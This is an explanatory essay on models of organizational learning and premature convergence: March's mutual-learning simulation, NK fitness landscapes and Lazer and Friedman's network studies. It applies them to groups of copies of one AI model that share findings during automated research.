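# Exploration–exploitation models of organizational learning and premature convergence, applied to copies of one AI model

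## What is premature convergence, and how is it modelled?

Premature convergence happens when a group settles on one solution and stops looking while better ones remain unfound. Researchers in organization theory, biology and computer science study it mostly with small simulations, in which simple agents search for solutions to a problem whose best answer the experimenter can look up. Sharing answers is a common cause, because members who copy a good answer abandon their own poorer ones, some of which could have led to something better.

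The subject now has practical importance for people who run many AI models at once. A developer can start a thousand copies of one model. They all have the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), but may differ in their prompts, in what they have read so far and in the random sampling of their words. The developer can also give them a shared forum, so that each copy immediately learns what the others found. Does such a group search better than one in which findings spread slowly?

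Small versions of this group already exist. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open research problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can supervise it, and let them share findings and code. They write that thousands of such agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. In one run each copy started from a different suggestion, and in another the copies were given none. According to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work by Anthropic, which makes Claude, the undirected copies soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as two human researchers had. Wen and colleagues sorted the group's work into eleven families of method and use the term "entropy collapse" for its narrowing to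 a few of them. The comparison varied the starting points but not the sharing, so it can't show whether sharing caused the collapse or whether nine identical models would have had the same ideas anyway.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. The paper also reports a result more favourable to sharing. A swarm of 45 agents with a common forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, while agents that worked separately found 21. The swarm used about four times as much text and searched more widely. In the parts of the code that both groups covered, the cost per vulnerability was about equal. The two groups found only 12 of the same vulnerabilities.

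### Exploration and exploitation

The standard terms come from organization theory. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, classed search, experimentation, play and risk taking as exploration, and refinement, selection, efficiency and execution as exploitation. Narrower definitions are easier to use in models. Exploration is trying options whose value nobody in the group yet knows, and exploitation is using or refining options the group already knows to work.

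Exploration and exploitation compete for the same time and money. March argued that an organization that only explores spends money on experiments but gains little from them, because it never develops any idea far enough. One that only exploits is likely to end in what he called "suboptimal stable equilibria", states that nothing disturbs although better ones exist. He expected most organizations to drift towards this second failure, because exploitation brings returns sooner and more reliably. Each success also adds skill at the activity, which makes further success more likely. An organization can therefore become so competent at an inferior activity that it never adopts a superior one it has hardly practised. March's simulation adds a social side to this argument, because in it slow learners leave the whole organization knowing more in the end.

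### Three activities that only work together

David Lazer and Allan Friedman, whose 2007 simulations found that fast communication can leave a group with worse solutions to hard problems, explained the underlying trap with a small example. An organization can adopt three activities, A, B and C. Each does harm unless the organization does all three, and then the combination does a great deal of good. Write 1 for an activity that the organization has adopted and 0 for one that it has not, in the order A, B, C, and give each combination an invented score:

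| Activities adopted | Combination | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 0.50 |
| A | 100 | 0.40 |
| B | 010 | 0.42 |
| C | 001 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 110 | 0.35 |
| A and C | 101 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 011 | 0.38 |
| All three | 111 | 0.90 |

Suppose a searcher starts at 000, which scores 0.50, and improves by hill climbing, which means changing one thing at a time and keeping the change only if the score rises. Changing A gives 0.40, changing B gives 0.42, and changing C gives 0.45, so the searcher rejects all three changes and stays at 000. More time would not help, because the searcher would only repeat the same three trials. Accepting a single loss would not help either. From 001, the two ways forward score 0.30 and 0.38, and the only change that raises the score leads back to 000. The combination 000 is a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though a better one exists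 elsewhere.

What counts as a small change depends on the searcher. Altenberg's *NK Fitness Landscapes* (1997) points out that nothing can be said about how a search will go until its allowed moves are specified, and that a new set of moves in effect creates a new landscape. A searcher who could switch all three activities at once would not get stuck at 000. Testing such combinations blindly soon takes many trials (twenty activities give 1,140 possible trios), but a searcher who understands why A, B and C belong together doesn't need to test blindly. This matters when applying the example to capable AI models.

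The starting point matters too. If a climber always takes the best single step available, it moves from any combination with one activity to 000, which has none, and from any combination with two to 111.

In a group of two, one member starts at 000, which scores 0.50, and the other at 110, which scores 0.35. Each copies the other whenever the other has the higher score. If they compare scores before trying anything, the second member moves to 000, leaving a position one step from the best solution, and both are stuck at 0.50. If they compare scores one round later, the second member has already tried 111, which scores 0.90, and the first copies it. The delay helps only when a member is already on the slope of a higher peak. Had the second member started at 100, it would have used the extra round to move to 000 on its own.

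Builders of AI research systems worry about the same mechanism. In *Agora*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe a shared record that 13 language-model workers used while working on one machine-learning problem for nearly 12 days. They warn that a leaderboard draws all workers to one region of the problem, because each builds on the best-scoring result and so makes the same choice as the others. After five days of concentrated search, they added displays showing how concentrated the work had become and which branches were neglected, and told eight of the workers to read these first. Within a day, workers began their first serious experiments on one part of the target model. The episode illustrates the concern, but there was no parallel run without the displays, so it is unclear how much the displays contributed to the change.

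### The NK model

Three activities create one trap, but to study groups, researchers need families of problems with many traps and a way to set the number of traps. They picture each problem as a landscape in which each place is a possible solution, neighbouring places differ by one small change, and height represents quality. A rugged landscape has many peaks, which are local optima.

The usual way to generate one is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman devised for biology. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, used it to study how antibodies improve during an immune response. In its simplest form a solution is a string of N yes-or-no choices, or bits. Each bit makes a contribution to the score, and the size of that contribution depends on the bit itself and on K others. The score is the average:

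score = (1/N) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)

Here cᵢ is the contribution of bit i, which depends on its own state and the states of its K partners. These K + 1 bits have 2^(K+1) possible combinations of states. For each combination, the modeller draws a random number between 0 and 1 and enters it in a table for bit i. The random numbers represent interactions too complicated to write out.

Kauffman and Weinberger work through a case with N = 3 and K = 2, where every contribution depends on all three bits. The string 100 has contributions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.83. Flipping the last bit changes them to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, so 101 averages 0.40. The remaining scores are 0.47 for 000, 0.50 for 001, 0.43 for 010, 0.53 for 011, 0.63 for 110 and 0.70 for 111. Only 100 and 111 score higher than all their neighbours. A climber who always takes the best step reaches the higher peak, 100, from five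 of the eight starting points and stops at 111 from the other three.

K sets how rugged the landscape is. When K = 0, each bit has a better state regardless of the other bits, so there is a single peak, and a climber can reach it from anywhere by correcting one bit at a time. A random starting point has, on average, half its bits wrong, so the average climb takes N/2 steps.

At the other end, K = N − 1, every flip redraws every contribution, so a solution's score carries no information about its neighbours' scores. A solution and its N neighbours have N + 1 independent scores, each equally likely to be the highest, so any given solution is a local optimum, or peak, with probability 1/(N + 1). With 2^N solutions, there are about 2^N/(N + 1) peaks, or roughly 50,000 for N = 20. Climbs at that size take only about three steps, because each step up halves the expected share of neighbours that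 score higher.

Between the extremes, neighbours resemble one another to a degree that K controls. One flip redraws K + 1 of the N contributions on average and leaves the rest alone, and from a formula that Altenberg gives, the correlation between neighbouring scores comes to 1 − (K + 1)/N. With N = 20 it is 0.95 for K = 0, 0.70 for K = 5 and zero for K = 19. Kauffman and Weinberger measured what this does to hill climbers by simulation. For N = 16 they obtained the following, apart from the single peak at K = 0, which holds by definition:

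| K | Local optima found | Average steps climbed | Average score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.6 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 26 | 8.1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 184 | 6.6 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1,109 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| 15 (the maximum) | 4,370 | 3.3 | 0.65 |

Climbers reach higher peaks with a little interdependence, but with a lot of it they get stuck early. The loss grows as problems get larger. With N = 96 and K at its maximum, the average climber stops at 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of a random guess, even though the best solution in the landscape does not seem to get any worse.

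At middling values of K, copying helps a group but can also lead all its members to stop on the wrong peak. Kauffman and Weinberger note that at K = 2 the highest peaks lie close together and can be reached by climbing from the widest areas. A colleague's good solution is therefore a useful hint about where to look, but there are still enough peaks for the whole group to settle on the wrong one. When K is at its maximum, a copied solution still provides its own score but gives no information about the solutions around it.

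Altenberg cites proofs that finding the best solution on an NK landscape is NP-complete once K reaches 2, if each bit's partners are chosen at random, so no known method solves every case in manageable time as N grows. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on rugged landscapes*, used an NK landscape to study firms and found that an organization's founding form has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting point influences which peak it finds.

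### Who hears from whom

A landscape describes the problem. To model a group, researchers add a communication network, in which linked members can see each other's current solutions. Density is the share of all pairs of members that are directly linked. Average path length is the mean number of steps between two members. In an efficient network, news reaches everyone in few steps, so the average path length is low.

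Networks with nearly the same density can have very different average path lengths. In a ring of a thousand members, each linked to two neighbours, the density is 0.002 and the average path is about 250 steps. If 999 of the members are instead linked only to one central member, the density is practically the same, but the average path is just under 2 steps. If every member is linked to every other, both figures are 1. A forum that every copy reads after every trial amounts to this last case.

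In most such simulations, members copy a solution only if it scores higher than their own. A good solution therefore spreads as fast as the network allows. A poor but promising one, like 110 in the three-activity example, is not copied, and survives only as long as the member who holds it keeps working on it.

### What a simulation can show

A simulation of this kind shows what follows from its assumptions. If members climb and copy under given rules on a given landscape, and groups that communicate faster end up lower, then faster communication is enough to cause the loss under those rules, because nothing else in the program could have caused it. The same mechanism may not govern a real group. Real members may copy less readily than simulated ones or reason their way across a valley, and the real problem may have only one peak.

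Connecting a model to a real case requires measurement. Kauffman and Weinberger did a version of this for antibodies. They set K at about 40 because their simulated climbs then matched the six to eight mutations that biologists observe as an antibody matures, and they derived further predictions that could be tested in the laboratory. For a research team, or a thousand copies of a model, the corresponding measurements would be how strongly the choices in the problem interact and how readily members drop their own line of work for another member's. Even with those measurements, an observer who sees a real research group converge usually has to guess whether it was premature, whereas someone running a simulation can often compute the highest peak and so knows when a group has stopped too early.

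## How does March's model work, and why do slow learners help?

In March's simulation of mutual learning, each belief is right or wrong regardless of the others, as in an NK landscape with K = 0. The landscape is not rugged, so anyone who could test beliefs one at a time would end up with all of them right. The simulated organization still gets stuck because none of its members can test a belief. They learn only from a shared body of belief, the organizational code, which changes only in response to what they believe.

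### The rules

In March's model, reality consists of 30 questions, which he calls dimensions. The true answer to each is +1 or −1, with equal probability. In a firm, one question might be whether customers would pay more for faster delivery. Each of the organization's 50 members starts with a belief of +1, −1 or 0 on every question, again with equal probability. A 0 means no opinion. On average, a member therefore starts with ten right answers, ten wrong ones and no opinion on the other ten questions. The organization also has a code, a list of 30 beliefs that represents its rules, norms and procedures. Every entry in the code starts at 0.

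Two kinds of learning happen in every period. In one, when the code has an answer that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p1, the socialization rate. When the code has no answer, members keep what they have.

The code learns only from members who know more than it does. The program counts right answers, and the members who have more of them than the code form a superior group. On each question, the program then compares the code's answer with the majority view in that group. If the two agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the code keeps its old answer with probability

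(1 − p2)^k

Here p2 is the code's learning rate, and k is the number of people in the superior group who disagree with the code on that question minus the number who do not.

Suppose nine members know more than the code, and the code's answer to one question is +1. Six of the nine believe −1 and three believe +1, so k = 6 − 3 = 3. With p2 = 0.5, the code has a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance of keeping its answer and an 87.5% chance of changing to −1. With p2 = 0.1, the chance of a change is only 27.1%.

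March notes in a footnote that a larger organization may have a faster-learning code at the same p2, because each extra vote makes a change more likely. He kept membership at 50 in the simulations he reported, but says the qualitative results do not depend on the number of members or questions.

Reality enters the model only when the program ranks members by how much they know. Neither the members nor the code observe it. The ranking shows who knows more than the code but not which of their beliefs are right, so the code adopts knowledgeable members' errors along with their correct beliefs. Members then copy both from the code. Because single runs depend heavily on chance, March ran each setting 80 times and averaged the results.

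### From a coin toss to a consensus

The first few steps show where the improvement comes from. Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, rebuilt the model from March's description and ran each experiment 10,000 times. They set p2 at 0.5 and reported the state of the code at each step.

At the start the code is blank, so almost every member belongs to the superior group. The members as a whole are no more likely to be right than wrong, so their first vote amounts to a coin toss on each question. It leaves the code with about 40% of its answers right (12 out of 30), 40% wrong and the rest blank. From then on, a member needs at least 13 right answers to have any influence. By chance, about eight of the 50 members start with that many. These eight have on average 14 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so a majority among them is more likely to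 be right than wrong. One step later, the code has 60% right and 32% wrong.

Both votes reflect the members' original beliefs, because in this program the code learns from the beliefs members held one step earlier. Members start to adopt the code's answers at the same time as the second vote, so their learning first affects the code at step 4. From then on, the outcome depends on how fast they learn. Chanda and colleagues compared two organizations. In one, about seven-eighths of the members learn slowly (p1 = 0.1) and the rest learn fast (p1 = 0.9). In the other, the proportions are reversed. The table gives the percentage of the code's answers that are right.

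| Organization | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly slow learners | 40.1 | 60.2 | 62.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 | over 80 |
| Mostly fast learners | 40.3 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 67.6 | 68.5 | about 70 |

The fast organization is ahead at step 6 but well behind at the end, so anyone who judged the two by their early results would pick the wrong one.

A member who adopts an answer from the code usually gains, because the code is closer to reality than the average member. But the adoption also removes a disagreement, and March writes that the code "can learn only from individuals who deviate from it". If the code has a wrong answer, only members of the superior group who still hold the right one can correct it. Fast learners soon replace their right answer with the code's wrong one, and when they next belong to the superior group, they vote to keep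 the error.

If the code's answer stays the same, a member with p1 = 0.9 has a 10% chance of still holding a different answer after one period and a 1% chance after two. With p1 = 0.1, the chance is 81% after two periods and still about 35% after ten. The code therefore has many more periods in which to adopt a slow learner's unusual belief.

Learning stops when all members and the code have the same answer to every question. No member then knows more than the code, so the superior group is empty, and members have nothing to learn from the code. This consensus is stable whether or not it is accurate. In the rebuilt model, about 18% of the code's answers remain wrong with mostly slow learners and about 27% with mostly fast ones. Both organizations have converged prematurely, as defined here, but the one with mostly fast learners has done so more severely.

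### Who gains from slow learning

In March's results, final knowledge is by far the highest when the code learns fast and members learn slowly. Members then keep their own ideas long enough for the code to adopt the good ones. When members learn from the code quickly, they reach consensus sooner, but that consensus is less accurate.

The two learning rates interact, however. When members learn fast, a slower code gives a better final result, probably because it leaves more questions blank at first. Members cannot copy a blank, so they keep their own beliefs on those questions for longer. The greatest benefit therefore comes from a difference in speed between collecting knowledge and adopting it, not from slow learning in every part of the organization.

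March also mixed slow learners (p1 = 0.1) and fast learners (p1 = 0.9) in the same organization. For any average socialization rate, the mixed organization ended up knowing more than one in which everyone learned at that rate. A small calculation suggests that this is because slow learners preserve a variety of beliefs. If every member has p1 = 0.5 and the code's answer does not change for five periods, about 3% of the beliefs that differ from the code survive. If half the members have p1 = 0.1 and half have p1 = 0.9, about 30% survive, almost all of them among the slow learners.

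After 20 periods in March's model, before the organization had reached consensus, slow learners contributed most of the gains from variety, but fast learners enjoyed most of them because they adopted each improvement soon after it entered the code. Fast learners did better when slow learners were present, while slow learners gained nothing from the presence of fast ones. If members can choose their own speed, nobody has a private reason to learn slowly while others learn fast, so the organization may end up with too few slow learners. Slow learners' disadvantage is temporary, since everyone eventually holds the same beliefs, but a member who is judged each quarter may never reach that point.

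The direction of slow learning's effect is more certain than its size. Chanda and colleagues later obtained March's original program and found steps in it that his article does not describe. They left these steps out of their own version because they thought the steps conflicted with the theory, and they attribute the minor differences between their values and March's to the omission. In both versions, slow socialization did better than fast, and mixed populations did better than uniform ones.

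The model also has no penalty for taking longer to learn. Its main results compare organizations after they have stopped learning, however long that takes. In the table above, an organization that had to act after six steps would have done slightly better with fast learners.

### Newcomers and a changing world

Turnover adds new disagreements to the ones that slow learners preserve. March modeled it by giving each member a probability p3 of leaving in any period and being replaced by someone with random beliefs. On average, newcomers know less than the people they replace, and turnover always lowers the average member's knowledge.

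Turnover makes the code worse after 20 periods when members learn slowly, because people leave before they have absorbed much, but a moderate amount improves the code when members learn fast (p1 = 0.9). Experienced members know more than newcomers, but most of what they know is already in the code. A newcomer who knows less overall may still have the right answer to a question that everybody else gets wrong.

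Turnover matters much more when reality changes. March let each of the 30 true answers flip with probability p4 = 0.02 per period, which changes 0.6 answers per period on average. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rises to a moderate level and then declines until it is no better than chance. This happens because members and code come to agree on everything and have no differences left to learn from, so their beliefs stay fixed while reality changes. For an organization with completely fixed beliefs, the surplus of right answers over wrong ones shrinks by 4% per period on average, halving every 17 periods. With turnover of p3 = 0.1, or about five of the 50 members per period, the code keeps a moderate level of knowledge.

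March's figure for this result seems to use a different scale from the one in his text, which defines knowledge as the proportion of reality that the code represents correctly. On that definition, a code that answered every question at random would score about 0.5, but the curve without turnover falls to 0. The scoring in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) probably explains the difference. Rodan, who had March's program to work from, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions, which gives a score between −1 and +1, with 0 at chance. If March's figure uses this scale, a value of 0.4 means that 70% of the answers are right.

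Turnover, much like slow learning, puts members' interests in conflict. In a changing world, a member benefits from having a secure position while others come and go, so March expected members to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for others. He also warned that the benefit of turnover depends on the newcomers, because recruits whose beliefs are already close to the organizational code add much less variety. This is a concern if every recruit is another copy of the same model.

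### Members who experiment

Members of March's organization never experiment, so every belief that ends up in the code was either held by a member at the start or brought in by a newcomer. Rodan let members experiment by replacing one of their beliefs with a random answer of +1 or −1. They could not see whether the new answer was right, but a lucky change could move a member into the superior group, from which the answer could reach the code.

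He compared three rules, which let members experiment on any question, only on questions where the code had no answer, or only on questions where they themselves had no opinion. Free experimentation worked best. In an unchanging world, knowledge rose with the amount of experimentation up to a point and then fell, because members who experiment all the time also discard right answers. The two restricted rules helped little even at their best. When reality was changing, only free experimentation kept the organization's knowledge up.

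The restricted rules failed because they directed experiments to the gaps in what people knew, and agreement soon removed those gaps. With fast socialization in an unchanging world, the rule based on the code allowed only about one attempted experiment in 150. Once the code had an answer, nobody could test it, so the organization could not discover whether it was wrong.

Rodan also found that with free experimentation, low socialization rates were no longer best. Turnover had a similar effect. At very low turnover, he reproduced March's result that slow socialization gave more knowledge. Faster socialization did better when more than about 3% of members left per period in an unchanging world, or more than about 10% in a changing one. If new variety keeps arriving, an organization can safely spread good answers quickly, and it needs to because people will not stay long. The best rate of turnover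 was about ten times as high with fast socialization as with slow.

March's warning against fast socialization therefore applies to organizations that have no other source of variety. He saw part of this himself when he found that moderate turnover helps organizations whose members learn fast.

Rodan also tested how much the process depends on choosing the right people to learn from. When length of service was the only way into the group that sets the code, the organization learned nothing. In a changing world, learning also fell sharply when he admitted members to that group who knew no more than the code. Chanda and colleagues report that if the code learns from all members equally, the members' learning rate doesn't affect what the organization finally knows. A slow learner's deviant belief is useful only if the organization can recognize that this member is worth listening to, which March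 assumed it could do perfectly.

### When members start with a shared bias

Members in March's model start out ignorant but unbiased, with as many right beliefs as wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues instead replaced a random 15% of each member's starting beliefs with wrong answers. Some of those beliefs were already wrong, so the average member started with about 28% right answers and 43% wrong ones.

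Voting amplified this modest shared bias, and the first vote left the code with 7% right answers and 84% wrong ones. With 50 members, wrong votes exceed right ones by seven or eight on an average question, and chance typically shifts that margin by only about six, so the wrong side usually wins. The ranking cannot correct the code quickly, because a member needs only a few right answers to know more than the code does. People with many wrong beliefs therefore continue to influence it.

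Slow learning now gives worse results. An organization of mostly slow learners ended with about 17% of the code's answers right, compared with about 35% for one of mostly fast learners. Members start out knowing more than the code, so learning from it makes them worse. Slow learners gradually lose their right answers for as long as the code remains bad. With mostly fast learners, the code recovers sooner, and the fast learners catch up with the slow ones by about step 8, when the slow learners still have more than 25% of their answers right. With mostly slow learners, the fast learners don't catch up until about step 30, when the slow learners have only about 15% right.

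The fast organization does better because it stops losing its slow learners' knowledge sooner. Slow learners are therefore still valuable, but having many of them no longer helps. Both organizations still do very poorly, and an organization like these would probably gain more from better evidence than from any change to its learning rates.

The reversal occurs when roughly 10% or more of the beliefs have been replaced. Chanda and colleagues found that this threshold falls as the number of members or questions grows. The arithmetic of voting suggests why adding members lowers it. With 200 members and the same bias, wrong votes would exceed right ones by 30 on an average question, while chance would shift that margin by only about 12. A larger group that shares a slight bias is therefore more likely to write it into its organizational code, which could matter for copies of one model if they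 make the same mistakes.

March's model of mutual learning does not show that organizations need a balance between exploration and exploitation, although he argued for one and is often read as having shown it. In the same experiments, Chanda and colleagues varied the share of fast learners so that the average socialization rate ran from 0.2 to 0.8. As the rate rose, final knowledge fell when members were unbiased and increased when they were biased, so an intermediate rate was not best in either case.

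### Learning from colleagues

People in real organizations also learn from one another, which March's rules exclude. Miller, Zhao and Calantone (2006) included this kind of learning in *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*. They gave each member a location, so that some colleagues were near and others distant, and treated part of members' knowledge as tacit. Tacit knowledge, such as how to judge whether a difficult negotiation is going well, cannot be put into a written code and passes only through direct contact.

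In their model, as Chanda and colleagues summarize it, learning directly from distant colleagues becomes redundant if the code already carries knowledge between them. This extends March's concern about official doctrine to any record that everyone reads, because such a record connects members across the organization even if they rarely speak. Tacit knowledge is an exception, since people still have to learn it directly from one another.

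Faster learning between colleagues can also increase the diversity of beliefs, as it often did in a 2016 model by Miller and Martignoni that Chanda and colleagues describe. Members in that model learn from one another without a code and sometimes forget what they know. A plausible reason for the result is that a belief several colleagues have copied survives when one of them forgets it. Members in March's model never forget, so copying there can only remove differences.

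### Slow learning without a group

In March's model, members explore only by failing to conform, so slow learning and exploration are almost the same thing. Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025), in *Cautious Exploitation*, separate the two. They point out that nobody in March's model acts on a belief and sees a result, and that the model identifies the better-informed members with certainty. In their model, a single organization learns from the results of its choices, and those results can be misleading.

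The organization chooses among 100 options over 100 periods. Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the organization does not know, so that even a good option sometimes fails. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. The organization has a belief q about each option's chance of success, which begins at 0.5, and it changes the belief only for the option it has just tried:

after a success, q becomes q + φ(1 − q)

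after a failure, q becomes (1 − φ)q

The learning rate φ sets how far one result moves the belief, and τ sets how often the organization tries options it does not currently believe are best. At τ = 0 it always takes the option with the highest q, and as τ rises its choices become more random. An organization that learns slowly can therefore explore a lot or never explore on purpose.

Suppose an option succeeds twice and then fails. With φ = 0.1, the organization's belief in the option rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and then 0.595, and falls to about 0.54 after the failure. This is still above the 0.5 assigned to untried options, so at τ = 0 the organization keeps the option. With φ = 0.5, the same results move the belief to 0.75, 0.875 and then about 0.44, so the organization switches after a single failure. The slow learner also switches, but only if failures accumulate.

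Slow learning with no deliberate exploration was the best combination in Levinthal and Schliesmann's simulations, and slow learning with a lot of exploration was the worst. The loss in the table is the shortfall from always choosing the best option.

| | φ = 0.1, τ = 0 | φ = 0.1, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | about 21% | about 44% |
| Options tried, out of 100 | 7 to 8 | about 60 |
| Chance of staying with a top-10% option from period 99 to 100 | about 100% | about 5% |

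The successful organization searched less and was more likely to get stuck on a mediocre option. But it succeeded because it kept a good option once it had found one. Fast learners lost about 32% at any level of τ.

Slow learning helps in both models, but for nearly opposite reasons. In March's model, it preserves variety among members, which lets the organization keep improving. In Levinthal and Schliesmann's, it prevents a single organization from reacting to bad luck, so the organization explores fewer options. Evidence that a team does better when it revises its beliefs slowly therefore would not show that the team benefits from variety.

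They trace the more familiar advice to explore moderately partly to a modelling choice. Earlier bandit studies set the belief about an option equal to its average result so far. Under that rule, each new result counts for less than the one before, and after many trials the belief hardly moves, so the organization needs deliberate exploration to keep searching. With ten options, averaging with the best level of exploration lost about 12%, and slow learning without exploration lost about 11%, so the two policies performed almost equally well despite prescribing very different behaviour.

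The advantage of slow learning disappears when results are reliable. In a version of Levinthal and Schliesmann's model where one trial reveals an option's exact value, fast learning with moderate exploration was best. An organization that never explored on purpose stopped at the first option worth more than 0.5, because it assumed that every untried option was worth 0.5. It converged prematurely even though it had nobody to copy. Whether a research group should learn slowly from its own results thus depends on how far it can trust one trial, which March's model leaves out.

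March's mechanism is more robust to these changes than the advice to learn slowly. When the code learns from the best-informed members, progress depends on people who still hold a right answer that the code lacks. An organization that agrees too early loses what they know. Slow socialization protects such answers if members start without a shared bias, the organization can recognize who knows more, and neither newcomers nor experiments provide enough variety. But an organization that needs an answer soon may do better with fast learners.

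## Why do efficient networks find worse solutions in Lazer and Friedman's simulations?

Members of March's organization could not test their beliefs and learned only from a central code. Lazer and Friedman changed both conditions in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their agents test changes for themselves and learn directly from their contacts in a communication network. The problem they work on is also rugged. Groups in efficient networks improved faster at first but ended with worse solutions than groups in which news travelled slowly. An earlier version, *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (2005), compares the efficient network to the hare and the poorly connected one to the tortoise.

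### The rules

The problem is an NK landscape with N = 20 and K = 5, so there are 1,048,576 possible solutions, and each bit's contribution to a solution's score depends on five other bits. Lazer and Friedman put the number of local optima at a few hundred, but Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016), in *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, counted 1,143 on average in landscapes of this size and ruggedness, or about one in every 900 solutions.

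One hundred agents start with random solutions. In every round, each agent looks at its contacts' current solutions. If the best of them scores higher than its own, the agent copies the whole solution. Otherwise it flips one random bit of its own solution and keeps the change if the score rises. An agent that copies tests nothing new that round, so only agents with no better-scoring contact explore.

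Lazer and Friedman's two extreme networks are a full network, in which every agent sees all the others, and a line, in which each agent sees only its immediate neighbours. The line has 2% of the possible links, and agents in it are on average about 34 steps apart. Lazer and Friedman tested every network on the same 1,000 landscapes, so none had the advantage of easier problems.

### The first rounds

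In the full network, every agent can see the best of the 100 starting solutions. In the first round, 99 agents copy it, while the agent that already holds it tests a change to one bit. The group is left with one solution, or two if that test finds an improvement. Since two random solutions differ in ten bits on average, most agents jump a long way and leave whatever slope they were on.

Once all 100 agents hold the same solution, none has a contact with a better one, so each tests a change to one random bit. The chance that all of them miss a particular bit is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%, so together they examine practically every neighbouring solution. In the next round, they all copy the best improvement. The hundred agents now achieve about as much as a single agent that always makes the best available one-bit change. They stop permanently when no such change helps. If that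 happens after five steps, they have examined little more than 200 of the million solutions.

Where an efficient network stops depends on which starting point happened to score best, and that score is a poor predictor of the height of the peak above it. At this K, the correlation between two solutions' scores is 0.70 if they differ in one bit, 0.32 if they differ in three, and 0.13 if they differ in five.

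In a footnote, Lazer and Friedman remark that the organization of the agents mattered more than their number. This may be because extra agents add little in a full network. Doubling the agents from 100 to 200 would move the best starting point, on average, from the top 1% of all solutions to the top 0.5%. After that, the extra agents would mostly repeat tests that others were already making.

Many more solutions survive the first round in the line. An agent keeps its own solution if it scores higher than both neighbours' solutions, which happens about a third of the time. A solution can also survive if a weaker neighbour copies it while its original holder switches to a better one. If all agents act at once, about 50 of the 100 starting solutions are still in use after one round.

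A line of five agents with invented scores shows what this preserves:

| Agent | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 (copied B) | 0.52 (copied B) |
| B | 0.45 | 0.52 (copied C) | 0.52 (test failed) |
| C | 0.52 | 0.52 (test failed) | 0.52 (test failed) |
| D | 0.40 | 0.52 (copied C) | 0.55 (copied E) |
| E | 0.48 | 0.55 (test succeeded) | 0.55 (test failed) |

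E starts with a worse solution than C but cannot see C, so it tries changing one bit of its own solution and ends up with a better one than C's. The improvement then starts to spread back along the line. In a fully connected network, E would have copied C in the first round and never tried that change.

In Lazer and Friedman's line of 100 agents, the agents were still using about 13 different solutions at round 16. A solution can move only one step per round in each direction, so by then even the most successful one could have reached at most 33 agents. A solution that started in the middle of the line would need 50 rounds to reach both ends. Meanwhile, agents elsewhere on the line keep improving other solutions.

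A group is more likely to find one of the really good peaks if it makes several climbs. If a single climb had a 10% chance of ending on one, 13 independent climbs would have a 75% chance that at least one did. The real gain is smaller because the 13 solutions in the line are not fully independent: some are variants of one another on the same slope. But the full network loses nearly all of that gain after one round.

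### The crossover

The full network had the higher average score until about round 18, when the line overtook it. In the long run, the line beat the full network on 845 of the 1,000 landscapes and lost on 26, winning 97% of the landscapes where the two differed. They tied on the other 129, presumably because both groups had reached the same peak.

One would expect the 26 losses from the mechanism, because the best starting point sometimes happens to lie below an excellent peak. A group that moves there quickly then loses nothing by abandoning the alternatives.

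Which network is better depends on how long the group has. The full network gives the better average after only a few rounds, because it immediately brings everyone up to the leader's level, but the line gives the better average if there is plenty of time. At intermediate deadlines, Lazer and Friedman found that moderately connected groups did best, because the densest networks had already stopped improving and the sparsest had not yet spread their best solutions.

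One summary sentence in the 2007 article's discussion reverses the short-run and long-run effects, which could mislead anyone quoting it. The article's results clearly show, and the abstract of the 2005 version correctly states, that a more efficient network improves performance in the short run and worsens it in the long run.

The comparison leaves out the time and resources that the search uses. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, used the same kind of model and measured resources by counting the bits that agents flipped while searching on their own. They compared a line, a full network and a ring in which each agent had four contacts. On problems with K = 10, better-connected groups ended with worse solutions but also used less time and fewer resources. If each test is an expensive experiment, a group might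 reasonably accept a worse solution.

### Density, shortcuts and isolated agents

The line has both fewer links and longer paths than the full network. To study the effect of density, Lazer and Friedman generated random networks with different numbers of links. Long-run performance first rose with density and then fell.

The rising part occurs because a very sparse random network breaks into disconnected pieces, and a good solution found in one piece never reaches the others. In a random network with as few links as the line, about 13 of the 100 agents would have no contact with anyone. At a density of 5%, fewer than one would be isolated on average. The line avoids this problem because its few links connect everybody.

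Isolated agents preserve variety indefinitely, but the group gains little from it. Transient diversity raises the group's average performance. This is variety in what the group is trying that lasts long enough for its members to find good options, then fades as the best of them spread.

To separate the effect of path length from that of density, Lazer and Friedman kept the number of links constant and rewired some of them to distant agents. This makes a small-world network, in which most links are local but a few shortcuts greatly shorten the paths between agents. The shortcuts made the network more efficient and the final solutions worse, so the harm does not come only from having many contacts. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found the same pattern on NK landscapes when agents copied the best of three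 sampled contacts. Nearly all their networks gave each agent 19 contacts, yet group performance rose with the length of the network's longest path (a correlation of 0.83).

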